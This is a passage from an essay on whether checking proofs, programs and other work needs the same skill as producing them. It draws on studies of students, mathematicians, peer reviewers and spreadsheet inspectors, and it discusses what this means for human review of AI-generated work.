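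The writing tasks may have measured checking as well as producing. In the other task, students had to write code to test a program that managed a group of zombies, and most of that code checked outcomes, such as whether the group was empty at the start.

Lister, Fidge and Teague (2009), in *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills*, studied a larger sample of 146 students. They had left out students who did poorly on simpler questions. Each remaining student traced three programs, explained four and wrote one, which had to find the items that occurred exactly twice in a list. Just over half wrote a program that worked or had only minor bugs.

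We can work back from the published percentages to the number of students in each group. If tracing at least two of the three programs correctly counts as being able to trace, the table looks like this:

| | Can trace | Cannot trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a good program | 76 | 2 | 78 |
| Did not | 48 | 20 | 68 |
| Total | 124 | 22 | 146 |

These results are close to those of the invented class. Almost everyone who could write the program could also trace, and so could 48 of the 68 students who couldn't write it. The correlation is 0.37, and the highest these totals allow is 0.45.

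But the pattern depends on the pass mark. If students have to trace all three programs correctly, only 86 pass. The number who wrote a good program despite failing at tracing then rises from two to 22, and the number who could trace but not write falls from 48 to 30. Nobody's ability has changed, so we should be careful about concluding from one nearly empty cell that one skill comes before the other.

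The pattern is also less clear for explaining. Of the 103 students who explained at least three of the four programs well, 65 wrote a good program, as did 13 of the 43 who explained fewer. A fair number of beginners seem able to write a working program without being able to say what other short programs are for.

Lister and colleagues conclude that students don't learn to trace, explain and write code in a strict order. They think most students need some minimal competence at tracing before they can explain code, and at both before they can write it systematically. After that, the skills reinforce each other. A student who has written a few lines has to read them to see whether they do what she intended, and may have to trace the program if it doesn't work as intended, so practice in writing is also practice in reading. Kirsten and Greefrath found similar checking in students' work on proofs.

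Simon, Lopez and colleagues, in *Surely We Must Learn to Read before We Learn to Write!*, noticed that the weaker students in one exam seemed to write code much more successfully than they read it. They couldn't confirm this with data from another institution, and statistical tests found no evidence for it. Comparing marks for different tasks can mislead, since a marker might, for example, give partial credit for an incomplete program but none for a wrong answer to a question about tracing code.

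### From following a program to finding its faults

Tracing and explaining code are still quite different from checking it. One of Lister and colleagues' programs goes through a list of numbers and returns "false" if it finds a number larger than the next one, and "true" otherwise. Seventy-one percent of the students correctly explained that it tests whether the list is sorted.

Suppose a programmer writing a program to check whether a list is sorted had written "larger than or equal to" instead of "larger than". The program would then reject the list 1, 2, 2, although most people would call that list sorted. A student could trace the program correctly on the list 1, 2, 3 without seeing a problem. She learns only what the program does by tracing it, so to find the fault she also has to think of testing a list with repeated numbers and know what the program should do with one.

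Research on debugging, or finding and fixing the faults in a program, comes closer to measuring this. *Debugging: finding, fixing and flailing* reports on interviews with 21 students in their second programming course, at seven colleges and universities. Each student did a programming task and a debugging task. They found 70% of the bugs, which were typical of a first course. Most of the good debuggers were good programmers, but not all of the good programmers were successful at debugging. Michaeli and Romeike (2019), who studied how schools teach debugging, cite several earlier studies as showing that debugging skill is distinct from general programming skill, though they too describe good debuggers as typically good programmers.

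The debugging interviews suggest that people who can do only one of the two tasks are mainly programmers who can't debug, rather than debuggers who can't program. This doesn't fit well with the view that checking is the lesser skill. If that view were right, anyone who can write a program should be able to find the bugs in a similar one, and so should some people who can't write it. In the invented class, the pattern from the interviews would move most people out of the lower left cell, which is the one that oversight depends on.

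One explanation, which also applies to Wentworth's halting example, is that someone writing a program can stick to methods she understands, while someone debugging it has to deal with whatever methods the writer chose.

A question in the exam that Lopez and colleagues analysed shows how this can happen. In a program for selling tickets, one line should have stored the ticket price, but it began with the word "double", which in Java creates a new, temporary variable. The price went into that variable and was lost, so the program always reported a price of zero. A student who has learned to write the line without the extra word can write such programs correctly for months without knowing what the word does, but she needs to know that to find the bug.

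But the asymmetry could also come from where the researchers set their cutoffs, as it does with tracing. Suppose that 12 of the 21 students counted as good programmers and only six as good debuggers. Then at least six good programmers would not count as good debuggers, however closely the skills were related. If the bugs had been easier, more students would have counted as good debuggers, and some of them might have been poor programmers. With only 21 students, a few people can also account for the whole pattern.

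Debugging also tests more than checking, because it includes fixing the program, which is a kind of producing. Someone who can tell that a program is wrong but can't repair it may count as an unsuccessful debugger, even though an overseer often needs only to recognize and reject faulty work. Debugging therefore looks more dependent on programming skill than simply judging whether a program is correct would.

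In other ways debugging is easier than an overseer's task, because the debugger usually knows there is an error and can run the program to see what goes wrong. Even so, it can be hard. Lopez and colleagues gave students an exam with programs that ran but sometimes crashed. The question told students that there was an error and what kind of crash it caused, and they only had to explain why it happened. They earned 25% of the marks, compared with 66% for finding errors in a program's grammar, which a computer detects automatically. A reviewer who has to decide whether a program contains any error has less information than these students had.

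## Why does checking a chain of reasoning call for skill in building one?

The studies of beginners suggest that people who write good proofs and programs tend to be better at checking them, but a correlation doesn't explain why. One reason is that authors leave things out. They write down their main steps and trust the reader to see why each one follows, so anyone who checks the argument properly has to do some of the reasoning herself. Consider this short argument:

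> The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … gets larger with every term. So it eventually passes any number you name.

Both sentences are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. It would follow if every sum that keeps growing eventually passed every number, and that is false, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … also keeps growing but never reaches 1. (The conclusion is true for a different reason. After the ½, the next two terms add up to more than ½, and so do the next four, the next eight and so on.)

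A step's warrant is the reason it follows from earlier steps, and it is usually left unstated. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, say that a reader has to notice that a step needs a warrant, work out which one the author had in mind, and decide whether it is true. Someone who accepts the argument about sums because both sentences are true has done none of these things.

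Selden and Selden say that checking a proof can be much longer and more complex than the written proof. The checker asks herself questions, recalls definitions and theorems, and constructs "subproofs" of things the author took for granted. She may end up with an expanded version of the argument, and then she is partly judging her own work.

Selden and Selden think that checking a proof and constructing one each entail the other. Kirsten and Greefrath's students, for example, checked their proofs while writing them. Checking usually requires construction too, because authors write for an idealised reader, but real readers know different things, and a checker has to construct whatever she is missing. Selden and Selden also distinguish between reading a line and assenting to it. Assent may take only a moment, but a checker who reads a line passively has made a mistake even if the line is correct,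 because she hasn't tested it.

### One hard line among easy ones

Argument C from their interviews shows how unevenly the work can fall. Slightly reworded, it goes:

1. Suppose n² = 3x for some whole number x.
2. Then 3 divides n².
3. Written out, n × n = 3x.
4. So 3 divides n.
5. Hence n is a multiple of 3 whenever n² is.

Line 1 puts the assumption into symbols, lines 2 and 3 repeat it, and line 5 repeats the theorem, so the proof depends on the step from line 3 to line 4. A reader who checks the lines one by one and finds four of them obviously right may feel that the proof is nearly complete, even though those four lines do nothing to prove the theorem.

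To fill the gap, the checker needs a reason why 3 must divide n whenever it divides n × n. The two cases in argument B would supply one, but B is a complete proof of the theorem, so she would have to do all of the author's work to approve one line.

She could also remember Euclid's lemma, the theorem that if a prime number divides a product, it divides one of the factors. She could then check line 4 in a moment, so how much a checker has to produce depends on how much she already knows. In Weber's 2008 paper, *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, eight research mathematicians judged this argument, and all eight thought of the lemma.

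The lemma didn't settle the matter for them, though, because they had been told that a student wrote the argument and didn't know whether the student was entitled to use the lemma. One reasoned that the exercise would be silly if the class had already learned the lemma. Five of the eight rejected the argument, two accepted it and one wouldn't decide.

A checker can also supply the wrong warrant. If she only half remembers the lemma, she might think any number that divides a product must divide one of the factors. She would then accept line 4, which is true, but also the false version with 4 in place of 3.

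### Larger and smaller steps

Authors decide how much of this work to leave to the reader. Take the theorem that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. A mathematician writing for colleagues might offer one line:

> n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), so it is divisible by 6.

For students, she might write:

> n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even, and one is a multiple of 3. So the product is divisible by 2 and 3, and therefore by 6.

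The last step still needs a warrant. A reader might assume that a number divisible by two others is always divisible by their product, but 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 and not by 24. The rule works for 2 and 3 because they have no common factor larger than 1. An author who didn't want to depend on the reader knowing this could replace the last sentence with a longer passage:

> The product is a multiple of 3, so it equals 3m for some whole number m. If m were odd, 3m would be odd too, because an odd number times an odd number is odd. But the product is even, so m is even. Then m = 2j for some whole number j, and the product is 6j.

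All three versions use the same idea. A reader of the one-line version has to notice the consecutive numbers, find a factor of 2 and a factor of 3 among them, and combine the two, which is most of the proof. A reader of the longest version only has to confirm some facts about odd and even numbers.

Mathematicians have long advised people to read mathematics with a pencil in hand, as an Oxford University Press blog post (2016) recalls. Readers use the pencil to fill in the lines the author left out. Selden and Selden think this advice does little for students, who don't know what to do with the pencil and mainly find slips in notation and calculation.

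### The search that checking avoids

Filling gaps is still usually much less work than finding the proof. Even the one-line version gives the reader the factorisation and the idea of looking at three consecutive numbers. Someone who starts from the bare theorem has to think of that or another approach that works, and may first spend an hour on one that doesn't. Selden and Selden say that constructing a proof requires more diverse ideas to come to mind at the right time, while a checker mostly reads from beginning to end.

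Suppose a solution has ten steps and the solver has three options at each. Only one sequence of choices works, and she can't tell whether she is on it until she reaches the end. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, and on average she will have to try about half of them, while someone checking her solution has to read only its ten steps.

Good solvers narrow the search. A solver who can rule out one bad option at every step has only 1,024 sequences left to try, and one who can rule out both bad options goes straight to the solution. To do this, she has to judge whether each step is sound and whether it leads anywhere useful. The checker needs only the first judgement, because the author has already shown where the steps lead.

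But when the author skips steps, the checker has to do some of the searching. If the author leaves out four steps in a row, the checker has 3⁴ = 81 possible routes across the gap. If the author leaves out all ten, the checker has the solver's whole task. Someone who tries to justify line 4 of argument C without knowing Euclid's lemma is in roughly this position. Sommerhoff and colleagues argued that validating a proof mostly doesn't require generating ideas. That is more plausible for proofs with small steps than for those with large gaps.

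### How mistakes accumulate in long solutions

Even when an author leaves no large gaps, a long solution gives the checker many chances to be wrong. Suppose she wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, her mistakes are independent, and she rejects a solution if she objects to any step. She would then accept a correct 20-step solution with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and wrongly reject it about 64% of the time. She would wrongly reject 23% of correct five-step solutions and 92% of correct 50-step solutions.

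If she were more lenient, she would reject fewer correct solutions but probably miss more flaws. To reject only one in ten correct 20-step solutions, she could object to no more than about one sound step in 190. The table compares a strict and a lenient checker on 20-step solutions, where each flawed solution has one flawed step. The first two rows are assumptions, and the other two follow from them.

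| | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to a sound step | 5% | 0.5% |
| Objects to a flawed step | 90% | 50% |
| False rejection rate | 64% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 96% | 55% |

The strict checker recognises only 90% of the flaws but rejects 96% of flawed solutions, because she sometimes misses the flaw and objects to a sound step instead. Her detection rate looks excellent, but she also rejects most correct solutions.

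In practice, a checker's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If she misunderstands a definition, she may object to every step that uses it, so her mistaken objections will be concentrated in fewer solutions. Her false rejection rate could then be well below 64%, though not below 5%. Reconsidering her objections could also help. If she withdrew four out of five mistaken ones, the rate would fall from 64% to about 18%, even if her mistakes were independent. But she might also withdraw good objections, as JB did in Selden and Selden's interviews after the interviewer helped him repair an equation.

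The model also shows that smaller steps don't automatically help. Splitting a five-step solution into 20 steps reduces false rejections only if the checker's error rate per step falls from 5% to below about 1.3%. That may well happen when the original steps were hard to follow, but splitting steps the checker already found easy gains little.

### Faults that show only in the whole

Someone who judged every calculation perfectly could still accept this argument:

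> Suppose n is not a multiple of 4. If n = 4k + 1, then n² = 4(4k² + 2k) + 1, which is not a multiple of 4. If n = 4k + 3, then n² = 4(4k² + 6k + 2) + 1, which is not a multiple of 4 either. So if n² is a multiple of 4, n must be too.

The calculations are all correct, but the conclusion is false for n = 6 because the proof leaves out numbers of the form 4k + 2. The error is in the final "so", but a reader who compares each line only with the line before it has no reason to notice. To find the error, she has to list the possible cases herself, which is how she would begin to write the proof.

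The same is true of an argument that proves the converse. If someone starts with n = 3m and correctly shows that n² is a multiple of 3, every step is sound, but the argument proves a different theorem. The reader will notice this only if she compares the argument's beginning and end with what the author claimed to prove.

Selden and Selden recommend paying more attention to the "proof framework", the opening and closing lines that a theorem requires. A direct proof of their theorem should begin by supposing that n² is a multiple of 3 and end by concluding that n is a multiple of 3. A checker can write down these two lines before reading the argument, sometimes without understanding all the mathematical terms. Selden and Selden suspect that students could learn to do this fairly easily. This check would expose a proof of the converse, but not a missing case.

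A reader can also divide a proof into a few main parts and ask whether together they would establish the theorem. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, call this modular reading and contrast it with reading line by line. It is a good way to look for missing cases, but the reader has to understand what each part is for, and authors often don't explain that.

### What mathematicians do with a doubtful step

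The eight mathematicians in Weber's study worked at a regional university in the southern United States. All had refereed papers for journals, but none specialised in number theory, the subject of the eight arguments he gave them. Four of the arguments came from Selden and Selden, and the other four were at the level of an advanced undergraduate course. The mathematicians thought aloud as they judged each argument, and only two had time for all eight.

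Between them, they read 225 statements whose validity they could judge. They accepted 122 immediately, rejected 20 and couldn't decide about six. In the other 77 cases, about a third of the total, they were unsure at first and then convinced themselves that the statement followed.

They constructed a subproof in only 15 of these 77 cases. In 33 they gave an informal argument, in 19 they relied on examples, and the other ten fitted none of these categories. One statement was that a number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 can't be a perfect square. One mathematician squared 2k + 1, got 4(k² + k) + 1 and saw that odd squares always leave a remainder of 1. Another squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, found remainders of 1, 0, 1 and 0, tried 24 as well and was satisfied.

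Supplying a warrant therefore often means producing less than the word "subproof" suggests. Trying a few numbers is an outcome check on a single step, which can expose a false statement but is only weak evidence that a statement is true. One of the harder arguments depended on the claim that any number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does too. This is true of 5, 13 and 17 but not of 9, whose only prime factor is 3. All eight mathematicians rejected the argument.

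Choosing good examples also takes knowledge. To test the claim that every positive whole number is a power of 2 (including 1) times an odd number, one mathematician tried powers of 2, then odd numbers, then even numbers that aren't powers of 2. Someone who tried only 3, 5 and 7 would have learned very little.

Of the 77 cases, 71 came from the harder arguments, so the mathematicians rarely had to stop and think about a step in the students' work before accepting it. They may still have been supplying warrants, but too quickly to report it. Selden and Selden point out that the feeling of assent can be the only conscious part of a fairly complex inference. Even these readers got stuck on harder material. One valid proof, which Weber had adapted from a journal, was about perfect numbers (numbers that equal the sum of their smaller divisors). Four of the eight mathematicians couldn't settle one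 of its statements because they couldn't supply what the proof's author had left out.

Their willingness to look for a warrant also depended on who had written the step. Four of them said they were more inclined to assume a dubious-looking step was wrong if a student had written it than if a mathematician had. Trusting mathematicians more saves time if they are usually right. But a reader who is good at finding warrants may find one for a step whose author had none, and so approve a better argument than the author wrote.

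### Where readers look

Inglis and Alcock recorded eye movements, which don't depend on what people can report. Their 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates, all from Loughborough University in England, judged six short arguments on a screen, including the four from Selden and Selden. Three of the six contained clear mistakes. The students accepted these flawed arguments in 28 of 54 judgements (52%), and the mathematicians accepted them in none of 36. The mathematicians did disagree with each other about the other three arguments.

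Total reading time did not differ significantly between the groups, but students spent 55% of it on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups looked at formulae for about six minutes over the whole experiment, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, where authors usually explain how one statement leads to another.

The mathematicians also moved their eyes from one line to another about 79 times per argument, compared with 53 for the students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines, as we would expect if the mathematicians were looking for the reason a line followed from the one before.

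To test this explanation, Inglis and Alcock took the argument with the false claim about prime factors and counted how often readers went from a line back to the previous one and then returned. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times for lines that needed a warrant than for lines that didn't, while students did it 5.0 more times. This is only modest support for the explanation, because the result was barely significant. Also, six of the eight pairs of neighbouring lines needed a warrant, so if the counts are totals, readers who went back and forth more everywhere would also show a larger difference.

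Students, too, looked back more at lines that needed a warrant. They may have noticed something was missing and then either given up sooner or failed to find it, but eye movements can't show which. In other subjects, brief training in explaining a text to oneself has improved comprehension. Inglis and Alcock suggest similar training could help people check proofs, but they didn't test this.

How mathematicians notice faults in a proof as a whole is less clear. Seven of the eight mathematicians Weber studied considered an argument's structure before its individual lines, and some said they first look over the whole proof. But the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study had used half their reading time, on average, before they first looked at the last line. Weber and Mejia-Ramos criticised this analysis. In *Skimming* (2013), Inglis and Alcock replied that the criticism relied on an invalid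 assumption, and in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (2018) they again found no evidence of skimming, this time with research papers.

People may be wrong about how they read. One mathematician said after the 2012 experiment that she typically scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed otherwise. *How Do We Read Formal Claims?*, an eye-tracking study of 34 students, also found that students didn't accurately report what went with success. Even without skimming ahead, a reader can compare an argument with the theorem. One of the mathematicians in Weber's study rejected argument D, which proves the converse of the theorem, near the beginning because its author was "assuming the conclusion".

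People may read an argument in much the same way whether they are told to check it or to understand it. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences between the eye movements of readers told to validate a proof and readers told to understand it. This fits Neuhaus-Eckhardt and colleagues' finding that the two tasks draw on one skill. A reader who wants to understand why a line follows has to find its warrant, as does a reader who is checking it.

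### Could the author supply every warrant?

If checkers struggle because authors leave out reasons, authors could include them. Readers would no longer have to notice that a reason was missing or guess what it was. They would only have to judge the stated reasons, and they might be able to do that without knowing how to build a proof.

This objection is partly right, as the longest version of the proof about n³ − n shows. A stated warrant is also easier to test than an unstated one. If the argument about multiples of 4 had included the claim "every number that isn't a multiple of 4 has the form 4k + 1 or 4k + 3", a reader could have tried 2, seen that the claim was false, and found the missing case without outlining the proof.

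But the reader still has to judge the warrants, and a false one can look convincing. Martin, an invented student, stated his false rule about coefficients openly, yet more than half of the students in Sommerhoff and colleagues' study accepted his argument. Each warrant may also need a further reason, and the author has to guess what the reader knows to decide where to stop. Only a formal proof, which a small program can check, avoids this guessing.

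Full explanations also have drawbacks. Inglis and Alcock expect that readers who never have to infer anything will engage less with the text, and that detail which helps weaker students may distract stronger ones. They leave the question of how many warrants an author should state to further research.

The checker can also return the solution and ask the producer to supply the missing reason, much as Christiano suggested rejecting programs that don't obviously halt. If whoever wrote argument C had tried to justify line 4, he would have had to find a proof or discover that he didn't have one. As with the programs, this protects the checker only if she notices that something is missing.

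## How well, and how fast, do experts check?

Experts know more warrants than students do, so they should notice more easily when one is missing or false. The mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking experiment rejected every clearly flawed argument, but those arguments were only a few lines long. Experts who review real work read much longer documents and usually have only a few hours for each.

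### Do experts agree about what is correct?

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, although they had all learned the subject long ago. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

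If an argument is either valid or invalid, a split like this means that many experts were wrong. When 100 people split 60 to 40, for example, at least 40 of them must be wrong. Inglis and colleagues suggest instead that mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity.

They also showed the mathematicians who had accepted the argument a reason others had given for rejecting it, and most kept their verdict. Someone who had overlooked a gap should change her mind when she learns about it, but someone who thinks the gap is small enough for a reader to fill has no reason to. The result therefore fits the idea of different standards, though people also dislike admitting mistakes.

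Weber's eight mathematicians had split over argument C for a similar reason, since they disagreed about what a student could leave out. In such cases, polling more experts may only show which standard is more popular. Telling the reviewers beforehand what an author may leave out would help more.

The disagreement may also be limited to borderline cases. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but considered both unusual and knew that colleagues might see them differently. They largely agreed that the more typical proofs were valid.

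Agreement about short proofs doesn't show that mathematicians would find a subtle error in a long paper. Later readers may also miss it. Greiffenhagen, writing about peer review in mathematics, distinguishes refereeing from the reading researchers do for their own work. Researchers often look for passages with ideas they can use instead of reading a paper from start to end. Hundreds of people may therefore rely on a theorem that only a few have checked.

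### Planted errors in medical papers

Researchers can measure accuracy more directly by inserting the errors themselves. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers, then sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article critical of peer review, a journal had already accepted the original papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each altered version.

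On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% each time. Some received training, face to face or from a self-taught package, but it helped only slightly.

The reviewers didn't spend very long on this. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, gives reviewing times from what appears to be the same trial. Trained reviewers took an average of 117 minutes, and the others took 109.

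The error the reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, which means assigning patients to treatments in a way that can make the groups differ from the start. It can ruin a trial, because any later difference between the groups might have nothing to do with the treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

An editor needs only one serious error to reject a paper, so a reviewer who finds three of nine may have done enough. If a reviewer had a 29% chance of finding each error, and finding one didn't affect her chance of finding the others, she would find at least one of the nine 95% of the time. But if a paper had only one serious error, she would miss it 71% of the time, and three such reviewers would all miss it 36% of the time. The altered papers were therefore probably easier to reject than most flawed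 papers that reach a journal. And since all three papers were flawed, the experiment can't measure how often reviewers reject sound ones.

Other evidence suggests that each reviewer sees only part of what is wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, puts the overlap between two human reviewers at only 3.4%. If each reviewer found most of a paper's faults, their lists would overlap much more. But reviewers also choose what to mention, and an editor may pick them because they know about different things. So the low overlap shows that another reviewer will probably raise new points, but not how many faults the reviewers all missed.

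### Making errors and finding them

Researchers have measured both how often people make errors when building spreadsheets and how often inspectors find those errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) collects the results. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets alone and got 3.9% of the cells wrong. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found about 60% of the errors. For computer programs, large collections of industrial data show error rates of 1.9% to 3.7% per line, and in experiments, inspectors working alone caught only 20% to 40% of errors.

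Panko concludes that people are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. They get 96% of cells right when they build a spreadsheet and find only 60% of the errors when they inspect one, but these percentages can't be compared directly. The first is a share of all cells, and the second is a share of the cells that somebody got wrong, which are probably harder than average. An inspector who approved every cell without looking would be right about 96% of them. To compare the two skills fairly, we would need to know how often the inspectors would have got the difficult cells right if they had built them.

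The figures are more useful for estimating what an inspection achieves. Suppose a spreadsheet's final result depends on 100 formulas, each with a 3.9% chance of being wrong.

| | Chance that a formula is wrong | Chance that at least one of 100 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before inspection | 3.9% | 98% |
| After one inspector | 1.6% | 79% |
| After three inspectors | 0.25% | 22% |

The calculation assumes that each inspector finds 60% of the remaining errors and corrects them without making new ones. The last row is probably too optimistic, because inspectors tend to miss the same errors. In a study by Anderson that Panko describes, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 40% of them found half of these errors, and fewer than 10% found the three hardest. If one inspector in ten notices an error, three inspectors will all miss it 73% of the time.

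Inspectors are especially likely to miss an omission, such as a cost left out of a spreadsheet, because everything that is there may be correct, as with a proof that is missing a case. Omissions made up 31% of the errors in one of Panko's experiments and 53% in another, where the wording of the task made it easy to forget a number.

Experience doesn't seem to help people find errors much. One study in Panko's survey found that people with more spreadsheet experience inspected faster but found no more errors. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and took steps to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors, close to the average for all the experiments.

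In mathematics, experts did much better than students. A possible reason expertise helped less with spreadsheets is that even students know most of what they need to check a simple one, so they are limited more by attention than by knowledge. If so, expertise would help more when checking requires concepts that students lack than when it requires staying alert through hundreds of easy cells.

The evidence on working spreadsheets is weaker than the laboratory evidence. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, note that the usual estimate, errors in about 5% of formulas, comes from only 43 spreadsheets in five studies, some of them quite informal. Panko's survey includes intensive inspections of 85 working spreadsheets, which found errors in 94% of them. Commercial auditors did most of these inspections and spent several days on each spreadsheet. Nobody knows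 how many errors they missed, and the 94% figure would be too high for spreadsheets in general if companies pay for such audits mainly when they already have doubts.

### The proof that referees could not certify

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 and submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The proof consisted of hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations.

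The *Annals* assigned the proof to twelve referees, who worked on it for several years. They found no serious error and said they were 99% certain that the proof was correct, but they could not certify it because they had no practical way to check all the computer calculations by hand and eventually ran out of energy. The journal published a version of the proof in 2005 anyway.

A 99% chance of being right would be excellent for a medical paper, but mathematicians expect more of a proof because they will build other theorems on it. The 99% figure was also only the referees' impression, and no one could compare it with their record on similar proofs because hardly any such proofs existed.

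More referees would have faced the same calculations, so Hales began a project to turn his argument into a formal proof that a computer could check line by line. He and his collaborators finished it in 2014. Hales estimated that the project took about 20 work-years and produced around 500,000 lines, The Indian Express reported in October 2026.

Most of that labour was more like producing a proof than checking one. Hales's team had to write out every justification that the original proof left to the reader, in a formal language where no step can be left out as obvious. A computer could then check the result. In the terms of complexity theory, the referees had received a solution without a good enough certificate, and the team spent 20 work-years making one.

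### How long does a review take?

OpenAI found that checking ordinary professional work took far less time than producing it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks for *GDPval* from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. The tasks included drafting documents and preparing spreadsheets and slides. For 220 of them, the researchers compared the time one professional needed to do the work with the time another needed to review an AI system's version.

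The tasks took an average of 404 minutes and the reviews took 109, a ratio of about 3.7 to 1. The professionals reported their own task times, which other people in the same occupation checked, while software recorded the review times. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives an average task time of 9.5 hours, which would make the ratio about 5 to 1. The review times are for a grader's first review of a task, so they include getting to know the request and any reference files. Later reviews of the same task would probably be quicker.

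The graders ranked two or more pieces of work by quality without being told which came from a person and which from an AI system. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, while choosing at random would produce 50% agreement on pairs without ties. As with the students who ranked their classmates' answers, a grader could choose the better of two reports without noticing that both contained the same wrong figure. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't plant errors, so the 109 minutes measure how long graders took to judge quality, not how many faults they found.

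Even this fairly quick review cancels much of the benefit of using AI. Graders preferred the work of GPT-5, then OpenAI's strongest model, to the professional's in 39% of comparisons. Suppose a professional lets the model try each task once, reviews the result, and does the task herself if the result isn't better than her own work would be. She spends 109 minutes reviewing every time, and 61% of the time she spends another 404 minutes doing the task. Including a few minutes for the model to run, she averages about 360 minutes per task, only 11% less than if she did every task herself. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of comparisons, she would take longer than if she worked without AI.

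A stronger model would save her more time, but reviewing its work would then take up most of the time she still spent. Even if the work were always good enough, she would spend 109 minutes confirming it. The calculation also assumes that her verdicts are right and ignores the consequences of approving disastrous work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this. When they had other experts re-examine the cases GPT-5 had lost, the experts rated roughly 3% of its deliverables catastrophic, with faults such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, they thought the model's version was better after all.

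Checking can also take much longer than producing. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls what a computer's other programs may do. It has roughly 8,700 lines of C code. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had designed and written it in about 2.2 person-years. Proving that the code does what its specification says took them about 20 person-years, or 11 excluding the tools and methods they developed along the way, so the proof took about five to nine times as much labour as the kernel.

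OpenAI's graders could stop once they had seen enough to prefer one report, but the seL4 proof had to cover everything the kernel might do with any input. The proof still assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked and that the compiler translated the code correctly.

How long it takes to check even a single piece of work depends on what the checker is looking for. A programmer could probably read a few hundred lines of the kernel in an afternoon and judge sensibly whether they were well written. The *BMJ* reviewers formed opinions in just under two hours but missed more than two thirds of the major errors. When people cite a short review time to show that checking is easy, we should ask which errors the reviewers would have caught in that time.

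### When there is more to check

AI systems increase the amount of work people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to complete twice as many pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

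The company reached the target after ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the change, because the total grew as well. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310. The number that went through without a written comment from a human reviewer rose from about 61 to about 245. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The median length of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

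Reviewers who suddenly have twice as much to read, in longer pieces, are unlikely to have become more careful, though approval without comment might mean that a reviewer read everything carefully and had no complaint.

He and colleagues didn't find a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with repairs than with new features. Perhaps the comments that disappeared had rarely identified important problems, or automated reviewers found those problems instead. Any damage may also take longer to appear, and these measures would miss many security holes and hard-to-maintain code.

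Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is elapsed time, including hours when nobody was looking at the code, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 109 minutes. The increase does suggest that pull requests were waiting in a queue. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, and other companies may have kept more or less of their human review.

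Mathematicians have begun to describe the same problem. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who uses AI in his own work, says AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, much as the internet did for communication. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he says people can suddenly produce thousands of theories about a scientific problem, and "now we have to verify them, evaluate them."

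On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an AI model. It withdrew three of them the next day. One had a plus or minus sign in the wrong place, which invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two depended on. The Indian Express reports that 300 of the remaining 719 main results had formal proofs, which leaves 419 that people would have to check by reading. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told the newspaper that researchers shouldn't have to do this without pay, particularly when the author may not have written the proofs for people to read.

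## Is a solution written to convince harder to check?

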